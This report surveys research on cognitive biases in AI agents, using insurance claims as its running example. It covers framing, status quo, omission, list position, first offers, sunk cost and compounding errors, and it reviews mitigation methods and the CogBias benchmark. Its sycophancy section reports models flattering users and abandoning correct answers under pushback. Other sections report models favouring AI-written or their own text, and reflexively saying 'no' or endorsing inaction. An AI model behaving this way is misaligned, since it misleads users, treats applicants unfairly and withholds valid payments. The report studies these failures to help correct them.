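Larger or more advanced models had more human-like preferences and more rational beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

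Across all four companies, the newer large models gave a 23 percentage point lower share of rational answers about preferences than the older large models, and a 41 point higher share about beliefs. Compared with small models of the same generation, large models' share of rational answers was 33 points lower for preferences and 24 points higher for beliefs. The evidence that size alone makes preferences more human-like is weaker, because the 22 point rise in human-like answers is based on only six questions and could be chance.

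The size comparison also relies partly on unofficial estimates, because most of the companies do not publish how large their models are. The paper treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scored higher on a standard test of knowledge, 88.7 against 86.5. The pattern may have changed since 2024. In Kraishan's tests of mostly newer models, framing on average pushed the models' decisions in the opposite direction from the one in which it pushes people's.

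Two tasks closer to real work gave similar results. In one, six models that could read charts were given 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. After an unusually high value, such a series tends to fall back towards its average. The smaller models forecast that high values would persist for too long, as people do. The larger ones got the next value about right, but they made the same error when they forecast five steps ahead or were given a more detailed description of how the series worked. An insurer's model with this bias would forecast too many claims for the month after a stormy one.

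In the other task, the models looked at price charts for 1,000 shares and decided how much to invest. The larger models' decisions generally depended more on the parts of a chart that catch a person's eye.

### Correcting the answers

Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the biases by adding instructions. Only one worked, a sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. On average across the twelve models, it raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs, though the result for beliefs is statistically weak. The gain is modest, since the large models often gave human-like answers to preference questions more than half the time. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points.

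Rational answers were less common when the model was given more detailed instructions. On three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, the team added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the sentence about the rational investor. Rational answers were about 10 points less common than with the sentence alone, though this difference could be due to chance. The team then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes described there. Rational answers fell by 29 points, and human-like answers rose by 20.

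The paper attributes this to too much information. Copying is another possible explanation, since the summary describes in detail how people choose. The experiment did not include an equally long text on another subject, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, an insurer should test any warning about bias before adding it to the agent's instructions.

The models also labelled each answer as intuition or analysis. The sentence about the rational investor made them report analysis 11 points more often, and answers labelled as analysis were about 40 points more likely to be rational. Once the researchers accounted for these labels and the models' stated confidence, the sentence had almost no separate effect. The sentence may work by prompting calculation, or it may only make the models more likely to call their answers analytical, since the labels are their own descriptions.

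### Existing policies

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs just because it is current. Suppose a family is living in a rented flat after a fire, and the insurer's agent must decide whether their house is fit to live in. In one file, the insurer already pays €900 a month, and the question is whether to stop. In an otherwise identical file, the question is whether to start paying €900 a month. If the agent continues the payments in the first case but refuses them in the second, the decision depended on whether the insurer was already paying.

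Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested 11 models for status quo bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). The university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that, when asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new.

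ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) explains that those percentages come from six of the 11 models. The researchers wrote 24 policy scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each policy once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts per model. In one example, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, at a loss of 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The chatbot advises against introducing the rule, but when the rule is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

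The odds of a recommendation to proceed were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so they can differ far more than the percentages do. DeWeerdt's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) describes the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course, but in percentage terms they were about twice as likely to approve an existing plan. Differences between models explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

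People also tend to favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. Participants who read that the layout was only planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. The description affected ratings more than whether the participant cycled or regularly drove.

Other tests on models found bias both towards and away from the status quo. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models playing 24 different people divided a budget between highways and car safety. They favoured whichever division the question presented as the current one, though GPT-4o did so less than the others. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards change on average. In that test, a manager chooses between two options, and the label "status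 quo" moves from one option to the other, so any preference for an option itself cancels out. Labelling an option may have less effect than asking whether to repeal something, but these studies can't establish that, because they also used different models and subjects.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. It often leads to the same choice as status quo bias, but the two can conflict. If a customer's cover will lapse unless the agent renews it, status quo bias favours renewing it, while omission bias favours letting it lapse. In the claims department, an agent with omission bias might refuse to enter a payment that is €800 too high but let an automatic payment with the same error go out.

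*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When following a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people did. A second, preregistered experiment with 490 people found the same bias.

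Cheung and colleagues also found a bias toward answering "no" in every model except GPT-4o, so the advice could change with the wording of the question even when the physical action stayed the same. People did not show this bias. An insurer can check for it by asking an agent, in separate runs, whether to release a payment and whether to withhold it. If the agent answers "no" to both questions, its answers contradict each other.

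This habit makes the Waterloo result harder to interpret. In the turbine example, answering "no" preserves the status quo both times, first when the question is whether to introduce the pause and then when it is whether to repeal it. A general tendency to say no could therefore look like a preference for existing policy. A tester can separate the two by also asking whether the existing rule should stay, so that keeping it requires a yes.

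Even smaller details can change how models judge moral dilemmas. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models' judgments changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

Moral dilemmas are also very different from routine claims, but models have shown stronger biases than humans in professional decisions too. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which models' biases in clinical recommendations were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors.

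### When a preference is defensible

Some of these "biases" may be reasonable preferences, depending on whose decision it is. Bini and colleagues asked models whether to accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and counted refusal as the human-like error. Claude 3 Opus refused in 66% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. The bet is worth $5 on average. Someone who needs the $100 for rent can reasonably refuse it, but an insurer has much less reason to. Over 10,000 independent bets like this, the insurer would gain $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $10,500, and would have about a one in a million chance of losing money overall. A cautious model that suits the policyholder may cost the insurer money.

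An existing arrangement can also deserve some protection. The family in the rented flat may have signed a lease because the insurer was paying, so stopping the payments could do harm that refusing them at the outset would not. An old policy may also have been tested by problems that a new one hasn't yet faced. Wynes says that favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice. To check whether an agent is responding to such reasons, a tester can state in both files that changing course would cause no expense or harm. If the agent still prefers the existing arrangement, that preference is harder to defend.

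Doing nothing is sometimes the right policy for an agent with limited authority, especially if a person can still act later but nobody can recover a mistaken payment. In that case, the insurer should write the rule down and apply it however the question is worded. Caution cannot justify refusing both to release a payment and to withhold it.

A lower bias score does not guarantee better decisions, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. An agent that refuses every claim would show no anchoring, framing or status quo bias, but it would wrongly refuse every valid claim.

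### Human text and human ratings

Researchers have proposed two main sources for these biases. One is the text models learn from. A language model learns to predict words, so it tends to repeat the most common patterns in its training data, as Dentella and colleagues note. If people regularly write as though losses matter more than equal gains, the model can learn to make choices that reflect this.

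Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments support this idea only indirectly. In one version, with two currencies of equal value, the models read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models also favoured Tenits, but this preference weakened as following it meant giving up more money, most clearly when the safe payment was worth only half as much as the gamble. The payoff evidently influenced the models' choices, as did the preference they had read about.

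In the experiment with research summaries, which reported that losses count 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Some of the apparent copying may therefore have come from following that instruction. All of this text was also in the prompt, so the experiments show how a model uses a description of human behaviour after it has been trained. Similar text might have a different effect during training.

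The other proposed source is training on human ratings, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Bini and colleagues conjecture that this training makes advanced models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They cannot test the first conjecture with their data, because all twelve models had received some training on human ratings.

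A direct test would measure the biases of a model that has learned only from text, then measure them again after training it on ratings. A second test would swap the ratings used to train two such models and check whether the biases depend on the original model or on the ratings. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

Huang, Bie and colleagues looked for anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which the model had shown the bias. They disrupted its internal calculations, restored them one place at a time, and recorded which restorations brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. The experiment located the effect within one small model but did not show what kind of training produced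 it.

The cause of a bias matters when an insurer chooses a reviewer, because a model from another company will probably have the same bias if it comes from text or rating practices that many developers share. The Waterloo study found small differences between models, which suggests that this is true at least for status quo bias in policy advice.

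## Biases in choosing between options and in repeated decisions

Besides working out payments, a claims agent may pick a builder from a list, decide which quote to accept, and return to the same claim many times. An option's place in a list or the style of its description can influence the agent's choice. Over a long claim, the agent also reads its own earlier work and the policyholder's replies, so one biased decision can affect the next.

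### Position in a list

To measure how position affects purchases, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop. It showed an agent eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, the team generated 500 pages with the positions shuffled and the prices, ratings, review counts and labels varied at random. They then fitted a model in which each product has a score U, the sum of contributions from its position, price and other features. The chance that the agent chooses product j is

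exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products.

If the eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time and the second product in the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the two right-hand columns. For Claude and GPT-4.1, a product that moved from the bottom row to the top could cost about twice as much and sell just as well. For Gemini, the same move was worth about 17% of the price.

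Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list, so page layout cannot fully explain the preference. The preferred position can change between model versions. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top, so an insurer that had corrected for the preview's bias would have made the official release's bias worse.

An option's position affects the choice more when the options are otherwise similar. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the only other difference was worth less than 3% of the price.

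Some tests have found almost no position bias. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation of a market run by AI agents, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) listed three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third business 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports little position bias in most models, and less than in people.

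GPT-4.1 showed a strong bias in the mock shop and almost none in the simulated market, so the setting must matter. In the shop, the agent had to choose from eight entries on a single page. The market listed only three, and the agent could message the businesses before buying.

### The first acceptable offer

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect in the same market. Each customer's agent searched for a business, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. Every model favoured the first offer, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. In such a market, a business can gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

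Taking the first offer can be sensible if waiting is expensive, but an agent that always does so is not comparing the cost of waiting with the likely saving. Suppose builders' quotes for a floor are equally likely to be anywhere between €3,000 and €4,000. The first quote averages €3,500 and the lowest of three averages €3,250, so getting two more quotes saves €250 on average. If the insurer is paying €30 a day for the family's temporary flat, it should wait two days for those quotes, which costs €60, but not ten days, which costs €300.

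The agents in Bansal and colleagues' market also did worse with more options. The team measured the value to customers of purchases that met all their requirements, minus the prices paid. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, this measure fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with a longer list get more early offers from unsuitable businesses and accept them, but did not test this explanation separately.

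Training may stop an agent from committing to the highest opening bidder before trying the others. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent had to sell an item listed at $34.99 to one of three buyers, whose opening bids were between $9.00 and $10.50. The untrained agent pursued the highest bidder, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached a buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training that rewarded good deals, the agent offered the item to all three buyers at the list price before choosing one.

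### Text written by AI

Models tend to prefer things that another model has described. Laurito and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in PNAS in 2025 and first released as *AI-AI Bias* (2024). They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described once by a person and once by each of five models. The same five models chose between the human description and an AI-written one, seeing each pair in both orders. On products, every model chose the AI-written text more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. For example, the models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

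*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favours its own writing. After separating out the general appeal of each writer's text and each model's general preference for AI text, it estimated a model's extra preference for its own text at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five points, so a large one is unlikely, though a small one may exist.

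Position bias was also strong in this experiment. In the runs that recorded positions, order alone typically decided the choice for about 40% of the items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, the bias pulled the results towards 50% and probably hid part of the preference for AI text.

A preference for text written by certain models can put strong job candidates at a disadvantage. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications. In the worst pairing of writers, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones only because a less favoured model had written their letters. The most favoured writer had an average advantage of 0.45 points when the evaluators scored the letter alone, and the largest advantage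 was 0.12 points when they also had the CV.

Some self-preference remained in that test. When the models could see the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially nothing extra. Pagan and colleagues also cite a much larger effect from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), in which models chose CVs they had written over equivalent human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. That comparison cannot distinguish a preference for a model's own text from a preference for AI text in general.

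A claims agent with this bias could favour a policyholder who used a chatbot to write her letter over one who wrote her own. The effect of adding the CV suggests that an invoice and photographs would reduce the bias. The risk is probably greatest where the agent has little evidence besides the letter, such as when it decides whether an account of a theft is believable.

### Past investment

The sunk cost fallacy is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose the insurer has paid €2,000 to dry a wet floor. Further drying would cost €1,500 and has a 40% chance of working. If it fails, the insurer must replace the floor for €3,200. Continuing would cost 1,500 + 0.6 × 3,200, or €3,420 on average, so it is cheaper to replace the floor now. The €2,000 does not enter the calculation because it is gone either way. With a 50% chance of success, however, continuing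 would cost €3,100 on average and would be the right decision, so continuing does not by itself prove bias.

Several tests have found no sunk cost effect in models. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, asked four models whether to continue with commitments such as a gym membership or a degree programme after bad experiences. Without an assigned personality, each model was as likely to continue when money had already been spent as when it had not. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no effect in gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But Bose's test states the poor prospects outright, which makes stopping an easy choice.

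Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it. OpenAI's o4-mini played an executive dividing $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. When that division had done poorly, the model gave it $4.65 million if it had made the original choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the classic version of this experiment instead invested most in a failing division they had chosen themselves.

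Two further experiments by Barkett and colleagues seem to show strong escalation, but both have problems. In one, pairs of models discussed the investment. Pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, and pairs with one model in charge did so in 46.2%. The averages given for these two groups imply that about 73% of the money went to one division overall, but the paper reports 48.7%, so at least one figure is wrong.

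In the other scenario, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was paying for a divorce and a child's tuition. The model gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. There was no comparison version without these pressures, and the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to favour the division.

A record of failed work can affect a model's decisions where a sum of money does not. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a record of unproductive searches affected Qwen3-Next by far the most. The effect was smaller in seven other models, which switched to a better line of search 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often than after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. Telling the agents that another assistant had done the earlier work made no detectable difference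 to any model, so the results are unlikely to be due to agents defending their own decisions. The agents may have continued the pattern in the record.

This helps explain why tests of escalation disagree. Malberg and colleagues measure escalation by comparing a model's willingness to reverse its own past decision with its willingness to reverse someone else's. A model that follows earlier work regardless of who did it would show no bias on that test. Escalation has been weakest where a short description gives the amount spent and makes the poor prospects clear. It has been more common where the agent must work out from a long record that its approach is failing, which is closer to how a claims agent works.

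### What the user seems to want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If a policyholder writes that she expects the full €3,500, a sycophantic agent might not subtract her €300 share. The agent should follow her wishes when the choice is hers, such as the colour of the new floor, but her expectation does not change what the policy covers.

Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to a question and asked the agent to check it. The guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

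The errors arose at different stages. After a wrong guess, Luna's searches were 55.5 points less likely to find any evidence for the right answer. The search tool matched words, so repeating the guessed name in a query was enough to bring up the wrong documents, and the drop may have had little to do with pleasing the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened the opposing evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. A check that only confirms the agent opened the right documents would miss their errors.

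Users can also object after the agent has answered. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models to judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, then told them each time that they were wrong. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of trials, with an average of 19.4%, and changed a wrong answer to a right one in an average of 6.1%. Those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop from the single-question test is 6.3 points. This discrepancy makes the size of the effect less certain, though its direction is clear.

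Agreeable advice can still help people decide. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Even so, the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers to objective questions more accurate. On average, 102 other models were similarly sycophantic, with no upward trend over time.

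Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit the idea that people use the information in the advice and correct for the flattery. When an agent pays a claim automatically, no person makes that correction.

### How a bias grows over a sequence

An agent that works in several steps usually reads a record of what it has done before each new step, so a biased decision becomes part of the evidence for the next one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and keep a running total. Errors in a model's own record made further errors more likely. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect occurred regardless of model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

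*The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds a similar effect in simulated household tasks. Adding failed actions to an agent's record made later success less likely, and the record's added length did not fully explain the drop. In the paper's wider comparisons, which include advanced commercial models, earlier errors were also associated with lower success, though harder tasks could cause both. These experiments studied ordinary errors, but a biased decision enters the record in the same way.

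How far a bias grows depends on how much the agent relies on its earlier output. Suppose that every month it revises the reserve for a fire claim, the amount the insurer sets aside. It gives a weight k to its previous figure and the rest to the documents, and an alarming letter from the builder adds €100 each time. If eₙ is the error after n revisions, and the first revision starts from a correct figure,

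eₙ = k·eₙ₋₁ + 100.

| Weight on the previous figure (k) | Error after 1 revision | After 2 | After 5 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €100 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| 0.3 | €100 | €130 | €143 | €143 |
| 0.9 | €100 | €190 | €410 | €718 |
| 1 | €100 | €200 | €500 | €1,200 |

For any k below 1, the error levels off at 100/(1 − k), which is €1,000 when k is 0.9. If the agent only ever adjusts its last figure, k is 1 and the error keeps growing. A one-off error of €900 shrinks to €24 after three revisions when k is 0.3, but it never shrinks when k is 1.

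Choices that are either right or wrong can also depend on one another. Suppose the agent decides whether each of 20 items on a repair invoice is covered, and gets 2% of these decisions wrong. If a small bias raises the error rate to 4%, the average number of mistakes per invoice rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of an invoice with no mistakes falls from 67% to 44%.

Now suppose the agent treats its earlier decisions as precedents, so that after the first mistake it gets 20% of the remaining items wrong. It makes 1.0 mistakes per invoice on average without the bias and 1.8 with it. The two-point bias now adds almost twice as many mistakes as it did when the decisions were independent.

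Shortening the record can limit this growth. The models that Sinha and colleagues tested did better when they saw only their most recent turns, which contained all they needed to keep a running total. A claims agent may need an invoice from months ago, so the insurer could keep the original documents in the record and remove the agent's earlier conclusions. It should then test the agent on whole claims, because a test of single decisions cannot show whether errors build up.

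## Warning the model about bias before it decides

The cheapest safeguard against bias is a warning of a sentence or two, added to what the agent reads before it proposes a payment. The insurer can rewrite the warning in minutes and doesn't have to train a model or pay for a second reviewer. Experiments on such warnings have produced conflicting results, partly because some test whether a model's answer stays the same when a bias trigger appears and others test whether the answer is right.

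### From a general caution to a tailored warning

A general warning tells the model to be careful without mentioning any particular bias, for example "Decide objectively and consider only relevant facts." Giving the model a role can serve the same purpose, but telling it to think as a rational investor helped only slightly. With a general warning, the agent still has to work out which facts are relevant, and it got this wrong when it proposed €4,100.

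A warning can also name the bias. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, put a single sentence such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias" before each question. They point out that this requires knowing in advance which bias to expect.

Another design shows the model worked examples of the bias. In *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models a sample exam question containing a misleading hint, with a wrong answer that followed the hint and was labelled as a mistake. A longer version added an example with the correct answer. An insurer could show its agent an old claim that the agent had overpaid because of a neighbour's payout, then a similar claim that the agent had settled correctly.

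The most elaborate design starts with a detector. This is a model that reads the case first, decides whether it contains a trigger, names the likely bias and writes a warning for that case. The agent then reads the case and the warning together. For the burst-pipe claim, the detector would pick out the sentence about the neighbour, label it as a possible anchor, and add something like this:

> The letter mentions €9,000 that another insurer paid after a fire in a different home. That sum is unrelated to the damage to this floor. Work out the payment from the invoice and the policy. Use any other amount in the letter only if it concerns this damage.

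A model can also rewrite the case instead of adding a warning. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasBuster, a set of 13,465 test prompts, and a method in which the model removes the bias from its own prompt before answering. People don't have to write examples for every bias, but the model has to run twice, as *BiasFreeBench* (2025) notes. Rewriting is also riskier than warning, because if the rewrite omits something important, the agent never sees it.

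### Effects on consistency

Sumita and colleagues tested their one-sentence warning on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which judged pairs of answers written by various models. To measure the bandwagon effect, they told the model that 80% of people preferred one answer, then made the same claim about the other. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 chose the supposedly popular answer both times in 52.4% of cases. A warning that named the bandwagon effect reduced this to 26.0%. For GPT-4, the share fell from 21.4% to 14.2%.

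The same kind of warning did not reduce order bias in GPT-4, which affected about 15% of pairs with or without it. With the warning, the model chose whichever answer came first less often (4.3% of pairs, down from 6.2%) but chose whichever came second more often (11.0%, up from 9.0%).

Sumita and colleagues also tried an instruction that reduces bias in people who label data online, which is to answer as most others would. GPT-3.5 then followed the supposed majority in 95.5% of pairs. The instruction was bound to worsen the bandwagon effect, but the result shows that a remedy for one bias can strengthen another.

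Instructions were even less useful against anchoring. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions from a game in which players predict things like next Sunday's temperature in Ottawa. For twelve of the questions, the prompt gave a fact, such as last Sunday's temperature, and another player's prediction, which was low in one version and high in the other. Lou and Sun then added an instruction to reason step by step, state general principles first, reflect on the answer, or ignore the other player's prediction. None of the four instructions clearly reduced anchoring in GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

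Their figures suggest that the instruction to ignore the prediction may even have increased its influence. On average over the twelve questions, GPT-4o's answers to the two versions were 78% as far apart as the two predictions, and this rose to 88% with the instruction. For GPT-4, the gap barely changed, from 88% to 89%. The wording may partly explain these results, because the instruction attributed the prediction to an "expert", whereas the original hint gave only a player's first name.

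Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better, but only on the eight questions where its original answer lay between the two predictions. On one of these, its average answer was 68 with no prediction, about 76 with the high one, 61 with the low one and 68.5 with both. The method failed on the other four questions. On one of those, the average answer rose from 234,700 with no prediction to about 453,500 with both.

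The insurer could copy this method by adding a low payout to balance the neighbour's €9,000, but the agent's proposal would then depend on which low payout the insurer chose. To choose the right one, the insurer would already need to know roughly what the claim was worth.

Detecting the specific bias may work better than giving the model a fixed instruction. In *BiasGUARRD* (2025), Wang, Kunnam and Ratala wrote 100 neutral descriptions of conflicts between relatives, colleagues, neighbours or friends. They added triggers such as emotional wording, or changed the order of the information. Models changed their judgment in 31% to 79% of cases. A system of several agents that detected the bias and chose a matching remedy reduced this inconsistency by up to 63.3%. If that is a relative reduction, a rate of 60% would fall to 22% in the best case.

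These conflicts have no computable right answer, so Wang and colleagues could measure only consistency, not whether the judgments were fair.

### Why CogBias found gains and losses

The benchmark *CogBias*, published in April 2026, tested how instructions affect four families of bias. Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B and reported the average changes.

| Family | Example | What the score counts | Change in points |
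|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | A rival's recent failure affects a forecast | Answers that match the model's own answer without the trigger | −4.4 |
| Information processing | The order of two texts affects which one the model prefers | Choices that match a reference ranking | −1.1 |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in a story | "Cannot be determined" when the story gives no answer | +5.9 |
| Response | The order of survey options affects the answer | Position independence (explained below) | +40.5 |

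The examples in the paper's appendix show that these changes compare a prompt that contains the trigger but no instruction with one that adds an instruction. For judgment biases, the instruction tells the model to think carefully and "base your decision only on the objective facts". The uninstructed prompt is the right baseline. For response biases, however, the second prompt also lists the options in a different order, which makes the gain of 40.5 points hard to interpret.

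One survey question asks whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. "Get better" comes first in the prompt without the instruction and last in the prompt with it. A model that always expects living standards to improve would switch from the first option to the last and appear to have lost a position bias, even though it gave the same answer both times and may have ignored the instruction. To isolate the instruction's effect, the researchers would have to shuffle the options in both prompts.

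The scoring formula causes another problem. If p is the share of answers that pick the first option, position independence is

1 − 2·|p − 0.5|.

This score is highest when the model picks the first option half the time. But many of the questions have more than two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the first one only 36.8% of the time. A model with no position bias could therefore score about 74 out of 100, lower than a model that slightly favours the first option.

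The loss of 4.4 points on judgment biases is equally uncertain, because "accuracy" here measures consistency with the model's original answer. Suppose a model estimates a project's chance of success at 70%, then at 80% after reading about a rival's success. An instruction to think carefully makes it more cautious, and its estimate becomes 60% whether or not the rival is mentioned. The bias is gone, but the answer is still scored as wrong because it differs from the original 70%. *CogBias* did not test the instruction without the trigger, which would settle the question.

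The instruction's effect also varied widely between biases, which the average does not show. It helped most with the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on events, where the share of matching answers rose from 16.5% to 24.2%. It did the most harm with hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards, where the share fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. The share also fell by almost 20 percentage points for the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it.

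The benchmark has about 100 pairs of prompts per judgment bias for each model, so a fall of 21 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 7.7 points is less convincing because it is the best of 30 results. Even if the instruction had no effect on any bias, the chance of at least one gain that large among the 30 would be roughly one in four.

Huang and colleagues recommend using instructions to reduce social and response biases, and describe this approach as effective and free of cost. The evidence for response biases is weak because of the reordered options. For social biases, the instruction told the model to answer "Unknown" if unsure, and the score counts "Unknown" as correct. An insurer would also need to know whether the model started to answer "Unknown" when the file contained the answer.

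### Changing the model's internal activations

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by altering a model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts that differed only in whether an instruction encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut or to question it. The average difference between the activations in the two conditions gave a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they replaced its activations h at a chosen layer with

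h − α·v,

where α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, this reduced their bias score by 26% to 32%.

The large reductions in Llama's bias required an α between 1.6 and 3.0. The paper's summary also says that Llama's general abilities hardly suffered, but the team tested those abilities on 25 other benchmarks at a much weaker setting, an α of 0.1, which reduced bias by 5% to 9%. In an early trial with ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% when α was 0.5.

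Qwen needed stronger changes for some biases, and these hurt its performance. When the team targeted judgment biases, Qwen's average score on the 25 benchmarks fell by 19 points, and its score on one set of medical questions fell by more than 50 points.

Random directions worked about as well as the ones the team calculated. In eight comparisons across the two models and four families, no difference was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. Disturbing the model in almost any direction seems to reduce the measured bias, so the method may not be removing anything specific to bias. An insurer that rents a model over the internet also can't use the method if it has no access to the model's activations.

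### Effects on accuracy

Schmidgall and colleagues tested whether a warning improves decisions, using 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added a sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that doctors most often make that diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and 62.7% with this claim added. A warning about the bias raised its accuracy to 72.0%. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 improved only slightly when warned.

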